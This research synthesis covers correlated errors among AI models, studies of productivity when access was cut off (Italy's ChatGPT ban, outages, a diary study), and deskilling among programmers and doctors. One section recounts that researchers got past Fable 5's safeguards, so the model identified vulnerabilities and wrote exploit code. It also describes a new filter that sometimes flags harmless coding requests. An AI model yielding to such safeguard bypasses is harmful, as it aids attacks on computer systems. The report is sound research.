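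Three other studies allow the same calculation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers estimates of unknown quantities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about events.

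| Models | $\rho$ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Ten models from different families (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 30 estimates from different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Three companies' forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting. If two people give every event a 70% chance and 70% of the events happen, neither has judged badly, yet their errors have a correlation of 1 because their forecasts are off by the same amount each time. But the three models were much less accurate than the human forecasters' combined predictions, and all three overestimated how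 often the answer would be yes. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, although the test would probably have missed a small effect.

When models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9% of those, judged by the majority view of 100 people. If their errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, including many that the majority vote got wrong.

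An office might use a second model to check the first and call in a person when the two disagree. Suppose each model is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the second model is also wrong in $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.05$, or 43%, of the cases in which the first is wrong. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 26% of the first model's errors go unnoticed. With independent errors and three equally likely wrong answers, fewer than 2% would.

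### The dispute over baselines

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement the analyst expects, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. Manish Raghavan had earlier helped to develop the hiring model described above, and Nikhil Garg had co-written the study of more than 350 models.

Differences in question difficulty can make two models' errors correlate even when the models have nothing in common except the test. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 5% chance of error, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. Two models that err independently on each question are both wrong on $(0.05^2+0.45^2)/2$, or about 10%, of all questions. An analyst who knows only that each model is wrong 25% of the time would expect both to be wrong on about 6%, and would calculate an error correlation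 of 0.21.

Jo and colleagues went back to the Helm and Hugging Face data with a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right as

$$P_{ij} = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Any correlation left over is a sign of monoculture. Once they allowed for difficulty, the correlations were much smaller, and some on Helm became slightly negative.

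But this method can hide real monoculture, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model is weak in the same area, the questions in that area look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the excess correlation almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

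They conclude that the Helm data can't settle the question. They still found some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, because the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who had developed them than to which subjects they were good at. They recommend that researchers choose a diverse set of models, justify their baseline in advance and report whether the result holds with other reasonable baselines.

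One reply is to estimate difficulty without using the models, as Kohli did by measuring how much 100 people disagreed about each question. The nine models' majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent. Difficulty for humans explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions. People's errors were also less correlated, with an effective number of 5.8 on the same data. This is good evidence that the models' shared errors aren't only due to hard questions, but it isn't conclusive, because a question can be hard for every model and easy for people.

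The choice of baseline also matters less to someone who depends on the models than to someone explaining their errors. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 10% of all questions, so a backup fails equally often whatever the reason. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy. A model trained differently may help if the shared errors come from similar training, but if the questions are hard for every model, the office needs trained staff or a different method.

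### From test questions to products

Some shared errors on benchmarks come from the tests themselves. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest shared pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letter when Ali rearranged the options, and it depended largely on one small model. This kind of error would not carry over to a program that drafts correspondence, which has no lettered options to choose from. Wrong answer keys can also make models appear to share an error when they all answered correctly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that 5.5% of the questions in its check might have had a wrong key, but leaving them out changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

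Experiments with software are closer to real work because the models have to write programs that run. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. In the repeat, AI coding agents built on models from several companies wrote 48 working versions. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, so using a different model would not necessarily have prevented them.

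Combining versions still helped a great deal. A single version failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, but a majority vote of three versions failed on only 131, and about two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the versions came from one model.

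None of these studies measured errors in the products that hospitals, lenders or councils use. A product adds its own instructions, documents and checks to the model. Two councils that use the same model may get different answers if only one has supplied the new benefit rules. Products can also make more similar mistakes than their underlying models do, for example if they all search the same out-of-date website.

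Newer models may make more similar errors than older ones and still fail together less often, because they make fewer errors in total. If two older models are each wrong 20% of the time, and the second is wrong in 40% of the cases where the first is, both are wrong 8% of the time. If two newer models are each wrong 5% of the time, and the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is, both are wrong 3% of the time.

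A council could test its own products fairly cheaply by giving 1,000 past letters to both its main product and its backup, and having experienced staff agree on the right answers without seeing the products' output. If each product is wrong on 5% of the letters, both would get the same two or three letters wrong with independent errors, and about 21 with a correlation of 0.4. Two clerks could also work separately through the same letters, which would give a useful baseline for how often the people the products replace make the same mistakes.

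## What happened when access to AI was cut off

A council can use old letters to test whether its AI products make the same mistakes, but it can learn how much work it would lose without them only by losing access to them. Few organisations would volunteer for that, but outages, bans and government orders have cut off access for millions of people, and researchers have used some of these events to measure the loss.

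### How an interruption becomes an experiment

Comparing people's output before and after they lose a tool isn't enough, because other things change at the same time. Italians lost access to ChatGPT in 2023 about a week before Easter, when many people work less anyway. Researchers therefore look for similar people who kept their access. Suppose Italian programmers made ten changes to their code in the week before the ban and eight in the week after, while French programmers went from ten to nine. The French figures suggest that Easter accounts for one of the two lost changes, which leaves one for the ban. If $Y$ is average output, the estimated effect is

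$$\beta = (Y_{\text{Italy, after}} - Y_{\text{Italy, before}}) - (Y_{\text{France, after}} - Y_{\text{France, before}}).$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the ban the two countries would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that directly, but researchers can see whether the two countries followed the same trend in the weeks before the ban.

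The result is an average over everyone in the affected country, including people who never used the tool and people who got around the ban. If 40% of programmers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those evaded the ban, only 30% lost access. An average fall of 6% across all programmers would then mean an average fall of 20% among those who lost access.

The loss measured when access is cut off is what remains after people have switched to whatever else they had, so it measures dependence. But the result applies only to the substitutes available at the time and to an interruption of that length. A study of one chatbot's absence for a month is a poor guide to what would happen if several providers failed at once, or if an outage lasted a year.

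### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The authority lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the concerns. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, but many programmers already used it. Their work is easy to study because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, publishes a timestamped record of every action in a public project.

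Within three weeks of the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers had fallen by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. The study compared Italian users with Austrian and French ones, about 8,200 people in all. The 50% figure refers to releases (finished versions of a program that others can install) and applies only to the roughly 4,600 users who listed an employer or other organisation.

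On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or about half. Over the four days compared, the three countries together had only about 440 cases of a user publishing a release on a given day, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about 9% to 91%.

The total number of actions on GitHub did not fall significantly, and neither did two broader measures of coding. Users without a listed organisation showed no effect. Testing four measures in two groups gave eight tests. If the ban had done nothing and the tests were independent, at least one would have looked significant at the usual 5% level about a third of the time.

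A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. It found no significant change in the share of Italian users who did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. The estimate was a rise of about 3%, with a margin of error from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. The one clear loss was in the share of users who closed an issue (a bug report or other task) on a given day, which fell by nearly a third, although closing issues is also rare.

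In the new paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. For two business days, these users were about 10% more likely to do some work on GitHub, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The researchers think the chatbot's wrong answers may have been slowing beginners down, though they acknowledge that it may simply have been distracting them.

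Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. They measured productivity by counting projects started, pull requests submitted and commits, which are saved sets of code changes. Productivity fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

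### Why one event gave three answers

| | First paper, 2023 | Its replacement, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | about 8,200 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the ban began | 2 business days | 4 business days | 4 weeks |
| Main measure | Any release that day | Any productive work that day | Number of coding actions per week |
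| Estimated change | −50%, only for users with an organisation | No significant change | −6.4% |

The measures would give different answers even if all the data were perfect. If a programmer normally makes five commits a day but makes only three without ChatGPT, the count used in the 2025 study falls by 40%. The 2024 paper's main measure doesn't change, because it records only whether the programmer was active that day.

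Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to time, because software projects run in cycles longer than four days. That may be part of the explanation, but their weekly figures don't show a growing loss. Compared with the last week before the ban, Italian productivity was down 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. The figures for the second and third weeks are indistinguishable from zero. The fourth week included Italy's Liberation Day, a public holiday that fell on a Tuesday, and some Italians probably took the Monday off too. The study adjusts for public holidays but not for extra days of leave.

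The two later studies are easiest to compare on the first week, which both cover. The margin of error for the 7.9% fall runs from about 2% to 14%, while the 2024 paper's runs from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. A fall of 2% to 4% would fit both, so the overall results may conflict less than they seem to, and the loss in that week may have been quite small.

The results for beginners are harder to reconcile. The 2024 paper counts half of all users as less experienced and the 2025 study counts a quarter as novices, so their results describe different groups of people. But the 2024 paper reports that its findings broadly held when it counted actions instead of active days. Data on who had been using ChatGPT would probably resolve the discrepancy, but neither study had it.

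The two teams even disagree about what people could switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. According to Bonabi and colleagues, neither had launched in the European Union by then. The launch dates they cite are convincing, but their list of alternatives omits Microsoft's Bing, which already used OpenAI's GPT-4. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. To see whether it had replaced ChatGPT, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They see no meaningful difference, and the margins of error overlap, but a smaller fall in the first group is what one would expect if Copilot had partly replaced ChatGPT.

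Some Italians also got round the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that the time people spent getting round the ban might explain the fall in output.

Bonabi and colleagues present their 6.4% as the gain from having ChatGPT, but they measured the loss from its removal, and the two can differ, as they do for satellite navigation. Their claim that access raises knowledge sharing (reviewing others' code, reporting issues and joining discussions) by 9.6% has a bigger problem, because knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban. It was higher after the ban than in the weeks before it, but Italians had ChatGPT in both periods.

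Of the three figures, 6.4% is the best estimate of the loss caused by the ban, but it applies to an early 2023 chatbot that could suggest code but could not edit files or run programs. The 50% figure still appears in the first paper's abstract, but it should no longer be used because the paper's authors have replaced it.

### Investors during ChatGPT outages

Researchers compare an outage with days when the service worked, because everyone loses the service together and there is no unaffected country to compare with. If ChatGPT fails from 11:00 to 13:00 on a Tuesday, for example, they compare trading in those two hours with trading at the same time on days without an outage.

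*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines American stock trading during eight AI outages between February and August 2023. The outages occurred during trading hours and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, and among professional investors.

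Trading volume began to decline markedly only about 30 minutes after an outage started. Lin infers from this delay that investors used ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. Half an hour is therefore a rough estimate of these investors' time to survive without the tool.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines only retail investors, who trade with their own money, and uses 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024. It covers 2,340 stocks in five-minute intervals and compares each interval with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days.

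| During an outage | Change |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Volatility of prices | −9% |

Volume could have fallen by anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and price impact by anywhere from almost nothing to about 30%. The figures for volume and trades also count a trade as lost if the investor only postponed it until ChatGPT came back. But some investors may have switched to another chatbot, in which case losing every chatbot at once would have a larger effect.

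Both studies found that price impact, or how far a trade moves the price, fell, but they interpret this in opposite ways. Cheng and colleagues see it as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, because informed trades move prices more. They also find that trading with AI makes prices more informative in the long run, so on their reading an outage does some harm. The retail study treats lower price impact as a sign of a healthier market, in which people can buy and sell without disturbing the price.

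That study also found that retail investors' opinions about each stock seemed to diverge more during outages and that stocks moved together less, which supports its conclusion. The strongest common pattern in an industry's price movements accounted for 14% of the variation, compared with 21% at normal times. If ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas, their mistakes no longer cancel out, just as ten lenders using one model all misjudge the same loan. An outage may then help the market even though each investor loses a useful tool. The two studies cover different investors and partly different years, so both could be right.

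### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how people cope without language models, which trading volumes and commits don't show. It asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without the models for four working days. They wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one, at least five times a day, and gave an interview at the end. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

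Nearly everything participants did instead of using AI would be hard to detect by counting output. Some lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her emails to her professor, decided that imperfect English would do. Others postponed tasks until the study was over. Participants found ordinary web searches laborious and misjudged how long work would take without help, and an English teacher ended up working overtime. They were reluctant to ask other people because they feared being a nuisance, although two of those who did ask found the answers better than a chatbot's. Several said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

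An undergraduate said she would not have taken part if a programming assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Any study that relies on volunteers has this problem, because the people who would lose most are the least likely to sign up, or they choose a quiet week. This study also had no comparison group and did not measure output, so its results don't show how much anyone lost.

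The study differs from the Italian ban in two ways. Participants gave up all language models, so they couldn't switch to another chatbot, and everyone around them still had access, which made going without feel like a competitive disadvantage. In a general outage, colleagues and competitors would lose access too, and a professor might expect less.

### Coding agents

All the outages and bans described so far happened in 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. Programmers now hand whole tasks to agents, so an interruption probably disrupts their work more. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of this effect, and the existing evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a startup founder's remark about an outage on 24 February 2026, but the founder offered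 no measurements.

Experiments that restrict access to AI have become harder to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that more developers were declining to join its study of AI and productivity because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most from AI, the study will underestimate how useful it is. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

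An outage avoids this problem because nobody can decline it. METR also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes about 4% of the commits on GitHub. A researcher could use commit records to identify Claude's regular users and compare them with users of another agent on a day when only Claude failed. The outages of 3 September 2026 would be a poor choice because OpenAI's agent also failed that morning.

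Such a study would need to be careful about what it counted. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effects of adopting AI coding tools on more than 100,000 GitHub users. It matched each adopter with a similarly active user from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The second column below gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The third column gives the fall that would follow if programmers lost all three and returned exactly to their old pace.

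| Measure | Level with all AI tools (1 = before) | Implied fall without them |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

The founder's 90% might therefore be about right for lines of code but about four times too high for finished software. Even the number of releases may overstate the loss to the public. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has risen, somewhat or sharply, in three of the four large app stores they examined, but that people's total use of newly launched apps has not risen in any of them.

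The effect shrinks along the way because people still have to review code, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready. A team that writes ten times as much code can't publish ten times as many programs if its reviewers are no faster. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so neither can easily replace the other.

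This bottleneck limits what a team gains from AI, but it doesn't limit what the team can lose. Take a simplified case with one stage of coding and one of review, equally important, and let $x$ be the amount of code relative to the time before AI. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

When $x$ is 2.8, output is 1.24, and extra code could not raise it above 1.26. If the agents become unavailable and the programmers resume their old pace, $x$ returns to 1 and output falls by 19%. If the programmers are out of practice and write only half as much code as they did before the agents, output falls by 51%, to 0.61. The 23% figure for releases is therefore a low estimate for any team that can no longer work at its old pace.

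The length of the interruption also matters. During a three-hour outage, a company might still publish every planned release because the code was already finished and waiting for review, but commits would fall at once. An analyst who looked only at commits would exaggerate the harm of a short outage. Release counts alone would miss the delay to work due weeks later.

These results cast further doubt on the first Italian estimate. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, AI affects releases least and raw coding activity most. The 2023 paper reported the opposite pattern, with releases falling by half and total activity unchanged.

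### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Italians lost ChatGPT because of one national regulator. The US government's order of June 2026 removed two models from the whole world.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

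Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive banned access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

American citizens lost access too, although the order did not cover them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify who their users are. With such controls, a similar order might cut off fewer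 people.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that access was cut off because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This account comes from a company with a strong interest in the outcome, and the government said much less in public. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

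On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms, about eighteen days after shutting it down. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there.

The restored model came with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Programmers whose work often triggers the filter therefore still lacked some of their earlier access to Fable 5 after the suspension ended.

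### A weak test of dependence

Customers had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. On 8 June they were doing all their work without it, and Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running throughout. Customers therefore lost the new model's advantage over the old one on the work they had moved to it. If a firm had moved a tenth of its work and did that part 20% faster, going back would have reduced its output by about 2%.

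The partners who used Mythos 5 may have lost more, since Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But they too had used it for only three days.

The same order could do far more damage after a model had been in use for a year. By then, firms would have written instructions for the model, tested their products with it and perhaps given up other ways of doing the work. Providers also retire old models, so firms might have no familiar one to return to. The world got through eighteen days without Fable 5, but that is no evidence that it could do without a model it had used for a year.

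The suspension is also hard to study the way economists studied the Italian ban. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide, so no country kept access to serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare Fable 5's first users with people who stayed on Opus 4.8, but people who try a new model within three days are probably unusual.

### A clear test of sudden withdrawal

The episode is much more useful as a test of how quickly a model can disappear. Customers had no date for the model's return, and how long they waited depended on negotiations they had no part in.

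Several common precautions would have failed. A company that reached Fable 5 through two clouds would have lost both routes, since the order applied to the model, not to the computers it ran on. A contract promising compensation for downtime would not have kept the work going. Switching to Opus 4.8 would have worked, but only because the government had named two models. If it had named their developer, customers would have needed another provider.

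Switching to another American provider might not have been enough for customers who needed the newest models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Rival providers can be subject to the same government even if they share no cloud, chips or software. A customer outside the United States who wanted protection from such an order would need a model from another country, or one already downloaded and running on the customer's own computers.

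## How working alternatives are lost

When the government took Fable 5 away, its customers could go back to a model they had been using the week before. Few fallbacks have been used so recently. An organisation that has relied on AI for years may still list its old way of working in its emergency plan but no longer be able to carry it out. Supply-chain researchers use two lengths of time to judge whether a fallback would be ready soon enough.

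### Time to survive and time to recover

A function is exposed if it would take longer to recover, by repair or by substitution, than it can survive without the supplier. The difference between the two times is how long the function would be unavailable.

*Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi et al.) describes how the carmaker Ford used a model of this kind. The model calculates the effect of losing each supplier before anyone estimates how likely that loss is. This approach suits AI, because nobody could have sensibly estimated the probability of the order of June 2026.

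According to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, time to survive should exceed time to recover at every site. It adds that 60 weeks of survival is usually far more than a company needs, so the company could hold less stock. Recovery can take place at a different site from the failure. Supply Chain Digest explains that if another plant can start making the missing part within a few weeks by adding a second shift, those weeks are the time to recover. For AI, the equivalent of the other plant could be a competitor's model or clerks doing the work by hand.

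When an AI system fails, its users have no stock to fall back on, unlike a car factory that can use the parts in its warehouse when deliveries stop. Whether they get through the outage depends on how much work people can do by hand and how long others will wait for the rest.

### A call centre and a codebase

Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls a day. An AI system answers 600, and 20 employees answer 20 each. The client may cancel the contract once 25,000 calls have gone unanswered in a year. If the AI system disappears at the start of the year, the employees can answer 500 calls a day with overtime, so 500 go unanswered and the centre reaches the limit after 50 working days, or ten weeks. It needs 30 recruits to replace the system. Finding them takes four weeks and training them takes three, so the centre recovers in seven weeks and keeps the contract.

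Now suppose the centre had kept only four employees. With overtime they answer 100 calls a day, and the centre survives for about five and a half weeks. It needs 46 recruits, which takes three rounds of training if each employee can train four people at a time. Recovery takes 13 weeks, so the dismissals that shortened the centre's survival also lengthened its recovery.

Software can keep running after the AI that wrote it is gone. Imagine a payroll company with 500,000 lines of code that AI agents wrote under the direction of five engineers, none of whom fully understands it. If every coding agent vanished, the program would go on paying people. The company would survive until somebody had to change the code. That might happen in eight weeks if a new tax rule is coming, or in three days if someone finds a serious security flaw.

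If each engineer can learn 1,000 lines a day, the five need 20 weeks to understand the whole program, but only two weeks if they know which 50,000 lines the tax rule affects. The company's exposure to the tax change therefore depends on whether anyone knows where to look. Even two weeks is too long for the security flaw.

The call centre can hire people who have answered telephones elsewhere, but nobody outside the payroll company has seen its code. New engineers could at best share the work of reading it. A rival provider's agent could also read the code, so losing one provider might delay the company by only a day or two. The 20 weeks apply if the company loses every agent capable of the work.

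### How well programmers know code they did not write

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well programmers understand code that a chatbot helped them write. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code alone and another with the chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the errors without help.

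| Code | Errors found | Average time on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

On average, the chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the search for the error. That net saving may not hold for larger programs, because each task was a single small function and the search came soon after the writing. A payroll program has thousands of functions that affect one another, and the person looking for the error may be doing so two years later. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one left the rest as "a problem for my future self".

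Agents probably leave their users with less understanding than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with 54 students cited by Oertel and colleagues, those who built a website with an agent remembered much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers, who reported that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often to find faults, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported almost no change in how often they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently, so they still get some practice at what they would need to do without AI.

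### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing the examinations they did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The estimated fall is 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

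The study did not assign patients at random, and its two periods fell in different seasons. If the later patients were healthier, the doctors would have found less disease regardless of their skill. The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors get worse in this way.

In a later Norwegian trial, doctors used the software and then worked without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

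| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start, but this doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so it includes a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss.

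Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital's first day without AI would resemble the Polish study, and its third month would resemble the Norwegian one. Most outages last hours, so the Polish result is more relevant to them. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have had little to lose, because the software never improved their results.

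### People who never learn the skill

Students and new employees who rely on AI may never learn the skills they would need to work without it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics classes. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that had safeguards to make it act as a tutor, and a third without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group without AI during practice, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without it, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

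A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools a success. Employers have the same problem, because they normally see only what their staff produce with AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment on adults as part of a programme at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Half could use an AI assistant, and then everyone took a quiz without it. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.

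Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it do everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
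| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may have scored higher whichever one they used. Still, the fastest group finished only two and a half minutes sooner than the group that asked about concepts, and scored 26 points lower.

### When people learn from the tool

AI can also leave people better at their jobs. One company gave its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, a tool that suggested replies, and they solved about 15% more problems an hour. The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for three months were still faster than before they had it, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. The gain during outages appeared only among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely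 from the start.

The estimates are noisy, and customers who write in during an outage may have different problems than usual. During outages, the researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether it solved the problem. But the result is plausible because the agents kept doing the job while they used the AI. They read every suggestion, adopted 38% of them on average, and saw how the customer reacted. Nobody gets that practice when an AI system answers customers by itself.

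*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained in colonoscopy with AI later did better on several measures of quality than those who trained without it, but the study compared only six doctors.

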